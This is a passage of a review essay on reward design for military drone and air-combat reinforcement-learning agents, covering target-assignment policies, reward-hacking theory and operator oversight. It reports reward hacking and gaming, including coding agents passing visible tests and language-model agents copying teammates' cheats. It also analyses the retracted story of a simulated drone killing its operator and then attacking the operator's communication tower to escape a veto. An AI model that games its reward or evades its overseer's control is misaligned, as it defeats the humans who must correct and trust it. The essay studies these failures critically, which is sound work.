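A single policy that directs every weapon avoids the problem of dividing credit among teammates. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, trained one to protect three zones from a swarm of explosive drones. The policy only decides which drone each weapon engages, so its job is closer to pure task allocation than any air-combat agent's. Palmas also gave each zone an explicit value, which makes the study a good test of how far such values determine the policy's priorities.

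### Fifty drones, four weapons and three zones

The simulated battlefield is a square 200 metres across. In each attack, 50 drones start near one edge and fly towards points in the opposite half, at top speeds of 10, 20 or 30 metres per second. Their routes are random but fixed in advance, so the drones do not react to the defence. Four weapons stand in a row across the middle. Each can swing sideways at 90° per second, fires only once it has locked onto its target, and takes half a second to recharge. The chance of a kill depends on how close the line of aim passes to the drone's true position.

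The minor zone has a value of 2 and a radius of 10 metres, the middle zone a value of 5 and a radius of 30 metres, and the major zone a value of 10 and a radius of 20 metres. The reward is zero at every step unless a drone hits a zone. It is then

reward = −Σ (explosive power of the drone × value of the zone it hits)

Palmas divides this by the damage the swarm would do if every drone got through. A given hit therefore counts for more in a light attack than in a heavy one, but the relative weights of the zones within an attack stay the same. The reward has no shaping terms, so the policy is rewarded only for preventing damage.

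According to the paper, the policy observes each drone's estimated position and explosive power, and whether the drone is still active. It also observes where each weapon points and whether it is ready. It picks one drone per weapon, and an action mask excludes drones that have already crashed or been shot down. With the mask, PPO needed about a tenth as much experience to learn the task as it did without it.

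### The hand-written rule and its mistake

Palmas compared the policy with a rule that ranks drones by their explosive power, their distance from the zones and the zones' importance. The averages over 500 simulated attacks were:

| | Hand-written rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Damage, as a share of the maximum | 52.14% | 40.70% |
| Time weapons spent locked on a target | 53.29% | 66.81% |
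| Weapon utilisation | 54.99% | 63.29% |

The learned policy reduced damage by 22%. How impressive that is depends on the quality of the rule, which Palmas gives as

score = (1 / power) × Σ [distance to zone / (value of zone × radius of zone)]

Power counts as 1, 2 or 3, and the sum covers all three zones. The rule adds 1,000 to the score of any drone that is out of the fight, so a low score must mean a high priority.

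Dividing by the zone's value looks sensible, but because the rule adds up the distances to all three zones, it has the opposite effect. Each metre between a drone and the minor zone adds 1/20 to the score, while each metre from the major zone adds only 1/200. The rule is therefore ten times as sensitive to a drone's distance from the least valuable zone. These are the scores for a low-power drone about to hit the centre of each:

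| Zone about to be hit | Value | Score | Priority under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 | 0.92 | First |
| Major | 10 | 2.95 | Second |
| Middle | 5 | 5.34 | Third |

Even a high-power drone about to hit the major zone scores 0.98, which gives it lower priority than a low-power drone about to hit the minor zone. Raising the major zone's value worsens the problem, because it lowers the scores of drones everywhere else and so raises their priority. Using the smallest of the three terms instead of their sum would correct the ranking.

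The code that Palmas released may differ from the printed formula. If it doesn't, the learned policy beat a rule that often defended the wrong zone, and the 22% is little evidence of how the policy would do against a good rule. Ranking drones by the loss they are expected to cause is a more promising rule, which Palmas lists as commonly used but did not test.

Some of the improvement probably comes from spending less time re-aiming the weapons, rather than from better priorities. The printed rule does not account for where the weapons are pointing, so it can send a weapon swinging back and forth between targets that are far apart. The learned policy's weapons spent a quarter more time locked on. Palmas found only a weak link between time locked on and damage in individual attacks.

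Learning may also have helped with the unreliable estimates of explosive power. The simulated sensor labels 10% of low-power drones and 30% of medium-power drones as high-power, and both types are much more common than high-power drones. As a result, only about a third of the drones labelled high-power from a single reading are high-power. Drones labelled high-power have an average power of about 2.0, compared with 1.2 for those labelled low-power, so the rule's weighting of 3 to 1 is much too high. A policy that observes the labels can learn this from experience, but an analyst could also calculate it from the sensor's error rates and correct the rule.

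### A near drone or a distant one

The zone values leave many decisions open. Suppose one weapon faces two low-power drones, one close to the minor zone and the other further away, heading for the major zone. Each shot has an 80% chance of success. The weapon can shoot once at the near drone and then turn, with time for one shot at the distant one, or it can turn immediately and have time for two shots at the distant one.

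| | Near drone first | Turn to the distant drone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the minor zone is hit | 20% | 100% |
| Chance that the major zone is hit | 20% | 4% |
| Expected damage | 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.4 | 1 × 2 + 0.04 × 10 = 2.4 |

Two policies that made opposite choices here would have the same average damage, but the major zone would be hit five times as often under one as under the other. If the major zone is a hospital and the minor one a car park, most commanders would prefer the policy that better protects the hospital. They could express that preference by giving the major zone a value of 20, which changes the expected damage to 4.4 for shooting the near drone first and 2.8 for turning at once.

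With the original values, which drone the reward favours shooting first depends on details of the training, such as the discount factor, which Palmas set at 0.998. If the policy makes a decision every tenth of a second and the distant drone would arrive two seconds after the near one, the hit on the major zone counts for about 4% less. The discounted damage is then 2.32 for shooting the near drone first and 2.38 for turning to the distant one, so the reward slightly favours the near drone, but only because its damage would come sooner.

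The policy also has to predict each drone's destination, because it does not observe it. If only half of the drones that look like the distant one hit the major zone, the expected damage is 1.4 for shooting the near drone first and 2.2 for turning to the distant one first. Halving the zone's value would have the same effect. Unlike that value, which is written in the reward, the prediction exists only in the trained network.

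In an article about the project, Palmas writes that the policy learned to hold fire when it was unlikely to hit. The reward does not penalise the use of ammunition, so holding fire helps only by keeping the weapon ready for a better shot. The published network has 200 outputs, one for each combination of 50 drones and four weapons, and none for "no target". A weapon can therefore hold fire only by switching to a drone it has not yet locked onto. Someone reading the list of chosen targets could easily mistake this for a change of priority.

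A commander also cannot change the zone values after training, as the planner's user could in the two-target example. The paper does not list the values among the policy's observations. The article's diagram shows a different input, 150 numbers labelled as distances between drones and zones. If these distances are weighted by value, as in the hand-written rule, changing the values would change the network's input, but the network would not have been trained on the new values. Palmas writes that the policy adapts to new layouts without retraining, but the zones and weapons stayed in the same places in the reported setup.

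### Damage in total and damage by zone

Palmas reports damage only as a total for all three zones. A picture of the end of one attack shows the policy protecting the major zone better than the rule does, and a video compares the policy and the rule in the same attack. Neither the picture nor the video shows how often each zone was hit over the 500 attacks.

The total could hide large differences. Palmas describes the drones' destinations in two slightly different ways, which could mean that the drones spread evenly over the ground or that equal numbers head for each zone. The maximum possible damage then divides as follows:

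| Zone | Share if drones spread evenly over the ground | Share if equal numbers head for each zone |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2% | 12% |
| Middle | 52% | 29% |
| Major | 46% | 59% |

If the drones spread evenly, the middle zone accounts for more of the possible damage than the major one, because it is more than twice as large. A policy trained to reduce total damage may well learn to concentrate on the middle zone, even if a commander assumed from the values of 5 and 10 that it would put the major zone first.

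The policy's average damage of 40.70% could mean that no drone ever reached the major zone, or that the major zone took 88% of its possible damage under the first reading, or 69% under the second, while the other zones took none. The real result is surely between these extremes, and the picture suggests that the major zone was fairly well protected.

Palmas also describes the policy as using "sacrificial zones" to shield more valuable ones. A commander may want this, but nobody chose which zone to sacrifice or how often. Because Palmas released the simulator and the trained policy, other researchers could count the hits on each zone without retraining.

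### Designs that keep some of the allocation in writing

Designers can also leave the assignment to a formula and handle the flying separately. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026) gives each pairing of a defending drone with an attacker a cost, and each attacker a value for being covered. A solver finds the best set of pairings, which the guidance system treats as a first guess. Several defenders can pursue one attacker, but each additional defender earns a smaller reward than the last. If the reward halves each time, an attacker worth 10 points earns the first defender 10 and the second 5. With equal costs, a spare defender would therefore go to an uncovered attacker worth 6 instead. An operator who wanted more defenders on the main threats could make the reward shrink more slowly.

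Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Method for Collaborative Target Assignment Against Heterogeneous UAV Swarms*, let a PPO policy choose the assignments but restrict it with several layers of masks. The masks remove unavailable interceptors, handle swarms of different sizes and prevent interceptors from overlapping. The policy cannot break a mask to gain more reward, so masks are a reliable way to set some priorities as explicit rules.

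A mask that strictly bans sending two interceptors at the same attacker can also rule out the better choice. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of success, and one is already assigned to an attacker that threatens a zone worth 10. Sending a second interceptor at that attacker reduces the expected damage from 2 to 0.4, a reduction of 1.6. Sending it at an uncovered attacker that threatens a zone worth 1 reduces the expected damage by only 0.8, but the mask would require this choice.

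A policy's orders can be understandable even when the policy itself is not. Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topçu (2025), in *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering*, trained a coordinator for two firefighting aircraft in a simulation based on the January 2025 Palisades fire in California. Every ten minutes, the coordinator gives each aircraft one of 24 tactics. Each tactic specifies what to protect, such as water sources or highly flammable vegetation, how to follow the fire and how to drop the water, so a fire chief could understand the order and overrule it.

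The priorities behind the orders are less clear than they look. The coordinator's reward is the change in this score:

score = 1 − 0.25 × (burnt area + cost + emissions + casualties) − 1 if the fire leaves the region

The score measures each of the four harms as a fraction of its maximum, and the maximum for casualties is the region's whole population. If 20,000 people live there, 200 deaths lower the score by the same amount as burning 1% of the maximum area. The 12 deaths that Çetinkaya and colleagues give for the real fire would lower it by 0.00015. The other three harms all rise as more land burns, so together they have three times the weight of casualties. Keeping the fire inside the region counts as much as preventing all four harms at their maximum.

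The coordinator averaged a score of 0.911 over its last 1,000 training runs, compared with 0.755 for randomly chosen tactics. The medians were much closer, at 0.935 and 0.888, which suggests that much of the improvement came from avoiding occasional very low scores. Çetinkaya and colleagues did not compare the coordinator with a fixed tactic or a firefighter's plan, so the result does not show whether learning was necessary.

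### Learned planners against optimisation

RAND also compared learned planners with conventional optimisation, in planning routes for a group of aircraft entering defended airspace. Conventional optimisation usually won, which did not surprise Scholl and colleagues because it is designed for well-defined problems. But an optimised plan solves a static problem, so a learned planner can respond better when a new missile site appears.

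Scholl and colleagues recommended learned planners for updating the routes of uncrewed aircraft, with operators reviewing the plans. A trained policy can suggest a new route in seconds rather than minutes. Even if that route is not the best available, operators can act on it while they work out a better plan with their usual methods. The researchers also wanted the Air Force to train AI specialists in mission planning, because people without that knowledge might not recognise undesirable behaviour and so could not write a suitable reward.

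Some later studies are more favourable to learning. *A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025) reports better results than selected exact and heuristic algorithms. An exact algorithm finds the best possible score if it finishes, so a learned method can beat it only on speed or when the exact algorithm runs out of time. *Dynamic Target Assignment and Cooperative Decision-Making for UAV Swarms* (2026) fits RAND's view that learned planners cope well with change. In the most crowded setting, its learned method lost only about 2% of its performance when the targets began to move, while the comparison methods lost much more.

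Learned policies can also discover when to act. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Resource Target Assignment Problem for Laser Systems' Defense*, trained five simulated lasers to defend against 50 drones. The lasers learned to delay some decisions until a better moment, as Palmas's policy reportedly did. In rural conditions, the mean damage rate was 99.65%, compared with 72.64% for the alternative. In desert conditions, it was 79.37%, compared with 51.29%. Because successes were very rare at first, Liu and colleagues added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bonus helps an agent explore, but it adds another reward term unrelated to which drones matter most.

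Explicit methods have also become much faster at responding to change. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) minimises the expected total value of the surviving targets, with a value specified for each target. The program plans every remaining stage of an engagement but carries out only the first, then checks which targets survived and plans again. With 400 weapons and 400 targets, the first plan took less than 3 seconds on a desktop computer and later ones took less than 1 second.

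Replanning over three rounds of firing roughly halved the value of the surviving targets, from about 2,460 with a single round to between 1,270 and 1,330. About 40 targets survived either way, so the improvement came from choosing which ones to leave. When 20 weapons faced 80 targets, replanning made no real difference because there were too few weapons to use what the program had learned.

At that smaller size, each plan took 0.04 seconds or less, so computing time alone is no longer a strong reason to prefer a learned policy for a problem like Palmas's. But the tests assumed that no new targets appeared after the start, and the formula does not include the time a weapon needs to turn. The formula also has no penalty for firing, so the program uses every weapon if any target survives to the last stage. Pytlak and colleagues suggest adding one, which requires only one more term.

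Even simple rules can do well. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a defender who fires a fixed number of shots per round and learns after each round which threats remain. Spreading the shots evenly is optimal when all threats are equally hard to stop. When some are harder to stop than others, rules that account for each threat's difficulty came close to the best possible results. A learned policy should therefore have to beat a carefully chosen rule before it replaces one, because the switch gives up a rule that people can read.

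Chen and colleagues also show that the best rule depends on the objective. A defender may want to stop all threats as soon as possible, maximise the chance of stopping every one before a deadline, or waste as few shots as possible. Minimising expected damage is a fourth objective. Suppose a defender has four shots, each with a 50% chance of success, against two threats that would cause 10 and 2 units of damage. Firing three shots at the first threat and one at the second leaves an expected damage of 2.25, compared with 3.0 for two shots at each. But the even split has a 56% chance of stopping both threats, compared with 44%. Palmas's reward favours the first plan, but the second is better if any hit would be a disaster.

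Explicit rules can also account for uncertainty. In *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, Pandey and Muniraj (2026) score each attacker by how soon it could enter the protected zone and how uncertain the defenders' information is. Their method reassigns defenders as the attack develops but limits how often they switch targets, so that they don't waste time. An operator can read each attacker's score and see why its priority changed.

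RAND advises operators to review learned plans, which is easier in some of these tasks than in others. The firefighting coordinator issues orders ten minutes apart, which leaves time for review. Palmas also intends the policy to support human operators, who could approve or change its recommendations, but the fastest drones in that simulation can reach the edge of the middle zone in just over three seconds, with dozens of others close behind. An operator could decide before an attack whether to rely on the policy, and could perhaps switch it off during one, but would not have time to check each choice of target.

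## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Researchers have seldom discovered unwanted behaviour in drones and simulated fighters by looking at the return, even though training maximises it. More often they found it when they watched the flight paths, when their agents lost to a rival, or when they tried a second version of the reward.

| Case | Reward terms involved | Unwanted behaviour | How it came to light | Likely cause | Remedy |
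|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND strike aircraft | Penalties for being shot down and for flying away | Circling out of range | Flight paths | Two penalties, and an algorithm that stayed stuck | PPO and closer starting positions (tested) |
| Lockheed's dogfighter | Reward for hits fades at close range, penalty for being hit does not | Breaking off attacks | A 16–4 defeat | Distance limits in the reward | None tested |
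| Heron's dogfighter | Equal emphasis on damage and own risk | Head-on near misses | Pilots and commentators watching | No cost for near misses, no sensor error | Safety limits for later agents on a real jet (tested) |
| Swiss escape policy | 0.1 points per step for keeping away | More defeats, more exits from the map | Comparison of rewards | Bonus at every step | Dropping the bonus (tested) |
| Swiss fight policy | Half of a teammate's reward | One aircraft type may have idled | Comparison of rewards | Credit assignment (suspected) | Individual rewards (tested) |
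| Xiang and colleagues' swarm | Weights on formation and collisions | Good formation with collisions, or the reverse | Trying several weights | Two conflicting goals | Merging separately trained networks (tested) |
| Li and Li's inspection drones | Reward shared by up to 26 drones | Missions running out of time | Success rate fell as teams grew | Noisy reward or learning collapse | Individual rewards (tested) |

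### Five causes

A bonus that the agent collects at every step is the easiest fault to check for. If an agent can collect b points per step forever, the bonus is worth b/(1 − γ). Before training, a designer can compare that figure with the reward for finishing the task. This check would have flagged both the hypothetical drone's bonus for circling and the Swiss escape policy's bonus for keeping away. Li, Gao and colleagues do not report γ, so readers cannot apply the check to their position reward.

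RAND's aircraft would have passed that check, because nothing rewarded them for circling. Their two penalties made doing nothing the best choice for an unskilled agent. Designers can catch this by comparing the reward for doing nothing with the reward for an unskilled attempt instead of a skilled one. The parked car in Knox and colleagues' review of driving rewards is a similar case.

Several published rewards leave out an outcome that a commander would care about, but researchers have observed little harm from this. One likely reason is that they tend to leave the same outcome out of their results, as Li, Gao and colleagues did with lost aircraft and RAND did with lost decoys.

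When the simulator leaves out a tactic's real-world drawback, the reward may still be exactly what the designer intended. Heron wanted to win the contest and did. A penalty for passing within 500 feet of the opponent could make up for the missing debris, but it is hard to see what reward term could make up for the missing sensor error, which has to be added to the simulator.

The clearest sign that an algorithm has failed is that another algorithm does better on the same reward, as PPO did at RAND. Li and Li compared two rewards, so we can't use their results to distinguish a noisy reward from a collapse in learning.

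Xiang and colleagues' swarm had none of these five faults. Both of its reward terms measured something the designers wanted, but the drones could not at first do well on both.

### Tested and untested remedies

None of the successful remedies in the table came from finding a better reward weight. RAND changed the algorithm and the starting positions, the Swiss group removed the harmful reward terms, and Xiang and colleagues changed the order of training. Some of these fixes had drawbacks. For example, RAND's aircraft got less practice at the approach.

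Other remedies remain untested in air combat, including Knox and colleagues' gradually rising crash penalty and the Swiss group's later move towards potential-based shaping. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes training a policy against a set of plausible rewards instead of one. For the two-target drone, the set might include every loss penalty from 6 to 12. A designer who wanted the best worst-case score would then choose target B, which scores 2.4 at a penalty of 12, while A scores 2.0.

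The broadest test of remedies comes from outside aviation. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, analysed 15,247 training episodes in video games, simulated robots and small test worlds. In controlled experiments, their remedies cut the frequency of exploitation by up to 54.6% and lowered performance by 9.1%. How often agents exploited a reward also depended strongly on how often it arrived and how well it matched the true objective. Experts labelled only 2,156 of the episodes, and automatic detectors labelled the rest. Shihab and colleagues also built three of the 15 environments specifically to provoke exploitation. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a drone swarm would exploit its reward.

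### A trap that the designers wanted

Surprising behaviour can also be exactly what the designers hoped for. Llanes, Williams and colleagues, in *Learning Cooperative Strategies for Drone Swarms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained small attacking drones to reach a goal defended by more agile pursuers. The researchers, from Georgia Tech and Sandia National Laboratories, wanted the attackers to lead their pursuers into colliding with each other, and they rewarded it:

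| Event | Two against two | Four against four |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker reaches the goal | +30 | +30 |
| Pursuer collides with another pursuer | +10 | +20 |
| Attacker collides with another attacker | −2.5 | −5 |
| Pursuer catches an attacker | 0 | −30 |
| Attacker leaves the arena | −5 | −5 |

All the attackers share the total, which the program divides by the number of attacker–pursuer pairs. Before that division, a collision between two pursuers in the smaller game earns 20 points, because the formula counts each pursuer separately, and two attackers that reach the goal earn 60. The collision bonus is safer than the Swiss distance bonus because a pursuer leaves the game after a collision, so the attackers cannot collect the bonus repeatedly. Attackers that crashed both pursuers and then idled would give up three quarters of the available reward.

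The attackers learned the trap. In the four-against-four game, they encircled the pursuers and made abrupt turns in small clusters until the pursuers bunched up and collided. Llanes and colleagues measured success by the share of attackers that reached the goal, separately from the reward:

| Training | Two against two | Four against four |
|---|---|---|
| Full team of pursuers | 94% | 54% |
| No pursuers | 11% | 8% |
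| One attacker against one pursuer | 9.5% | 7.5% |

These figures are for pursuers that anticipate the attackers' movements. Against pursuers that simply chase, the fully trained teams did better, at 96.5% and 86%. An existing hand-designed guidance method reached 79% in the two-against-two game with the anticipating pursuers.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking if training on the substitute reward leaves it with a lower true reward than some ordinary base policy. By this test, the trap is clearly a tactic rather than an exploit if the true reward is the number of attackers that reach the goal and the base policy is one trained without pursuers. The result depends on both choices, though. Heron's head-on attack also counts as a tactic if the true reward is the contest score, but it could count as an exploit if the true reward included a large enough penalty for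 near misses.

A good tactic in the simulator may still exploit the simulation. The pursuers follow fixed rules, observe only their own target and have no way to avoid each other, while the attackers know which pursuer is chasing which attacker. Real defenders could share their positions and steer apart, which might remove most of the tactic's benefit. Llanes and colleagues also saw signs that the attackers had learned to mislead the pursuers with vertical movements, which may not work against pursuers that use a different guidance rule.

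Llanes and colleagues flew the two-against-two game with real miniature drones, and the trap worked there too. But in that flight they counted two pursuers as having collided when they came within 0.5 metres of each other, rather than the 0.2 metres used in the main simulations. The flight shows that the attackers can draw the pursuers together, but it is weaker evidence that the pursuers would actually crash. Llanes and colleagues also did not test a reward without the collision bonus, so it is unclear whether the attackers needed the bonus to discover the trap.

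Automatic detection would have trouble with such cases. One of Shihab and colleagues' detectors flags action sequences that are unusual compared with normal episodes, so it could easily flag the trap just for being new.

### Why an imperfect reward leaves room for exploitation

Theorists call the reward used in training a proxy when it stands in for a true reward that expresses what the designer really wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite order:

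J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J is a policy's expected return under a given reward. In the two-target drone example, attacking A has a higher J than attacking B under the designer's loss penalty of 6, but a lower J under the commander's penalty of 12.

Their main theorem covers the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities. On that set, two rewards that never disagree must rank every policy identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same score. The proof uses the fact that expected return is the sum of each reward multiplied by how often, after discounting, the policy earns it. If two rewards rank policies differently, some small change in how often the policy does each thing will raise one return and lower the other, and such a change is always possible when the policy's probabilities can be adjusted freely. Considering only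 policies that score well on the proxy does not avoid this conflict.

Simplifying a reward can be safe when the agent's choices are limited. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning two of the rooms never ranks a worse result above a better one. But a reward for cleaning only the attic ranks cleaning just that room above cleaning both of the others. In this example, a designer can safely leave rooms out of the reward as long as together they matter no more than any single room that remains.

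That rule fails once outcomes are uncertain, as they are in combat. If every result were certain, a reward that ignored cheap decoys would do no harm, because destroying a target always matters more than saving a decoy. Under uncertainty, the same reward favours sacrificing a decoy to raise the chance of destroying a target by one percentage point, a trade that a commander who values a decoy at a tenth of a target would refuse.

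The theorem shows that a bad change exists, but it does not show that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and write that careful designers have usually avoided reward hacking in practice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not indicate whether the resulting policy does good or harm. Hackable rewards can produce both a drone that sacrifices slightly too many decoys and one that never attacks.

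*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the argument to simulators. A simulator is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in simulation but lower in reality. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies. For any small, finite set, a designer can nearly always find a safe simplified reward, but not necessarily a safe simplified simulator. The paper also derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out reversals above a chosen size, but in air combat a short horizon hides losses that come later.

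The paper also proves that whenever a faulty simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, some faulty reward would produce the same wrong order in an accurate simulator. So a tester who knows only that training favoured the wrong policy cannot tell whether the reward or the simulator is at fault.

### Do more capable agents exploit more?

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, a COVID outbreak and blood-glucose control, and in the Atari game Riverraid. Larger networks often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. The true reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the policy's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size.

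In one traffic simulation, the aim was short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto a highway with little disruption. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. This left its passengers stuck but kept the average speed high, because the more numerous cars on the highway could keep moving quickly.

The type of flaw seemed to matter. Four of the five rewards that measured the wrong thing or covered too small an area did harm, compared with one of the four that gave the right goals the wrong weights. Nine hand-picked rewards are too few for a firm rule, and Pan and colleagues also found that longer training on one of the seemingly harmless weightings lowered the true reward. Still, their results suggest that designers should check for outcomes the reward leaves out before fine-tuning its weights.

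Riverraid is the closest of the four to air combat, since the player flies an armed plane. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks scored higher on both measures. But some agents survived by exploiting a bug that halts the plane at the start of a level while the game continues.

In the air-combat cases, greater ability seems to help agents escape traps such as circling, but it also lets them use exploits that require skill. At RAND, the better algorithm circled less often. Heron's attack depends on extremely accurate aim, so a less capable agent could not have benefited from the absence of sensor error.

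Research on language models is similarly mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that visible reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size, much like the abrupt changes Pan and colleagues saw. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in 30 programming tasks. Every coding agent passed nearly all the tests it could see, but stronger models did better on hidden tests that combined the same features. The gap between the two scores also grew with program size. This gap is an imperfect measure of exploitation, because a weak model can fail the hidden tests through ordinary coding errors.

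*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that most known reward hacking is harmless and that designers can usually fix it. It also proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed reward for outcomes will produce catastrophic results. In the paper's model, random behaviour is safe and the danger comes from capability. The assumption that random behaviour is safe fits armed drones poorly, because a drone that fires at random can hit its own side.

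Cheating can also spread without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 94% of language-model agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat on a programming task cheated too. Those agents had fixed weights and picked up the cheat from a shared record of their teammates' work, whereas a drone's policy learns an exploit from the reward during training.

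### The simulated drone that turned on its operator

The best-known story about a drone exploiting its reward does not describe a real experiment. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's summary, quoted in Willison (2023), described a simulated test in which a drone had to destroy missile sites, with a human giving final approval. In that account, the drone had been trained to prefer destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator who got in the way. Verdict quotes Hamilton as saying the drone "got its points by killing that threat". According to PolitiFact, he said that after further training not to kill the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

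The story spread widely, and on 2 June the society corrected its summary. Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run such an experiment and would not need to run one to see that the outcome was plausible. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, also told reporters that the service had conducted no such simulation (Air Force Times, 2023; Defense One, *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’*, 2023).

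As a thought experiment, the story describes a reward that omits a penalty for killing the operator. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on four of them. A drone that obeys earns 60 points, while one that first kills the operator earns 100 if it can then fire without approval. The story therefore requires a simulator in which the drone can attack its own operator and a weapon that can fire unless the operator forbids it. If the drone needed an explicit order for every shot, or earned points only for approved targets, it would gain no points by killing the operator.

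The part about the tower is more realistic. The designers penalised one way of silencing the operator, and the drone switched to another. RAND's researchers saw a real example of such a switch when they penalised flying away and their aircraft began to circle.

### How strong the evidence is

The Swiss test of escape rewards by Selmonaj and colleagues is the best evidence from air combat that a reward term caused bad behaviour, because they changed that term and measured defeats separately from the reward. RAND's comparison of algorithms is also persuasive because the difference was so large, but it is stronger evidence about the algorithm than about the penalties.

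The behaviour of the two dogfighting agents is well documented, but the evidence for its causes is weaker. Lockheed's reward formulas are a convincing explanation for its agent's behaviour, but nobody has published a test of the same agent with corrected formulas. It is also unknown how many of Heron's wins depended on perfect information.

Other faults, such as the incentive to free-ride in Gavin and Bronz's reward for net-carrying drones, are so far visible only in the formulas.

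Exploits are probably under-reported. Designers often adjust a reward until the behaviour looks right, as Knox and colleagues found for driving, and then publish only the final version, without the earlier failures. The faults that remain are likely to be ones that a win rate does not reveal, such as heavy losses on the winning side.

Surveys of the field give rewards little attention. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) classifies 24 groups of studies by 11 properties, including the mission, the simulator and the learning method, but not by reward. Pierron and Lahire compare 22 studies and do not include reward exploitation among the four limitations they say researchers often mention: unrealistic sensors, a narrow range of scenarios, unrealistic communications and slow training. Only six of the 22 studies have open code, so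 outsiders would struggle to check most of the others for exploits.

Another possible reason researchers seldom mention exploits is that serious ones are rare in finished policies. The published evidence cannot show whether this is true, because an agent that wins without exploiting its reward can have the same win rate as one that wins with unacceptable losses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends reporting the training reward separately from an independent measure of performance, and treating it as a warning if the reward rises while the independent measure falls. This would still miss an exploit present from the start of training. For an air-combat team, the independent measures would need to include its own losses and friendly kills as well as its wins.

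## Why a commander cannot read the trade-offs in a trained policy

If developers reported a team's own losses and friendly kills beside its wins, a commander would know what the policy did in its tests, but not how much it would give up to save one more aircraft. In a planner that uses a written formula, that number is a weight. The argument that a commander cannot read it from a trained policy has five premises, which are not equally strong: the deployed policy does not contain the reward; the reward would not determine the number anyway; behaviour does not reveal the reward; win rates mix good trades with bad ones; and a new priority may require new training.

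### The reward stays with the developer

Engineers install only the policy network in the aircraft. With methods such as PPO, they can leave out both the reward function and the critic, because the policy needs neither to choose an action. The installed network contains many parameters, but none of them is the penalty for losing a drone.

The developer could give the commander the reward function as a document, but that would solve only part of the problem. Lockheed's team published its formulas, and a close reader can see that the reward for hits fades at short range. A reader can also see what the designers left out, such as a penalty for friendly fire in the three-dimensional rewards of Selmonaj and colleagues.

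### The reward does not settle the exchange rate

Suppose the commander gets the document and finds a penalty of 12 for losing a drone, as requested. In the two-target example, the drone should then attack the safer target, B, because A is worth the risk only if the penalty is below 11. But what the policy learns also depends on when losses occur in training and how dangerous the simulated enemy is.

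| Training conditions | Effective price of a lost drone | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Loss follows at once, enemy as dangerous as the real one | 12 | B |
| Loss follows 100 steps after the kill, discount factor 0.99 | 4.4 | A |
| Simulated enemy half as dangerous as the real one | 6 | A |
| Late loss and a weak simulated enemy | 2.2 | A |

The effective price is the price that would lead a planner to make the same choices as the drone if the planner used the real dangers and did not discount. In three of the four rows, the drone attacks A even though the reward function contains the commander's own number.

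The mix of training scenarios also affects the trade-offs a policy makes. A network receives most of its corrections from the situations that occur most often in training, so its trade-offs in rare situations may be close to accidental. Training can also fail to find the best policy. In the invented reward used to illustrate RAND's circling aircraft, a kill earned 10 points and a loss subtracted 10. An observer who thought the aircraft could attack with 96% success but had chosen not to would wrongly conclude that a loss subtracted more than 240 points.

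If the discount factor, the opponents and the scenarios are all on file, an analyst can correct for them and work out the exchange rate from the reward when a drone has only two options. In a fight that lasts thousands of steps, the analyst would have to run the policy and measure the exchange rate from what it does.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Watching the policy is the natural alternative. A drone that attacks A has an effective price below 11, but the price could be 10, 6 or zero. Ng and Russell proved the general version of this in 2000, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which asks what reward an observed agent is maximising. For a task with a finite number of states, they showed that a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every alternative action a,

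(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state. P_π gives the probabilities of moving between states when the agent follows the policy, P_a gives them when it takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expected return from each state under the policy. The condition therefore requires that switching to another action for one step never leads, on average, to states with a higher expected return.

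A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this condition for every policy, since all actions then earn the same reward. Multiplying any solution by a positive number gives another solution. Ng and Russell's algorithms therefore need an extra rule to choose among these rewards, such as preferring one under which the observed policy outperforms its alternatives by a wide margin.

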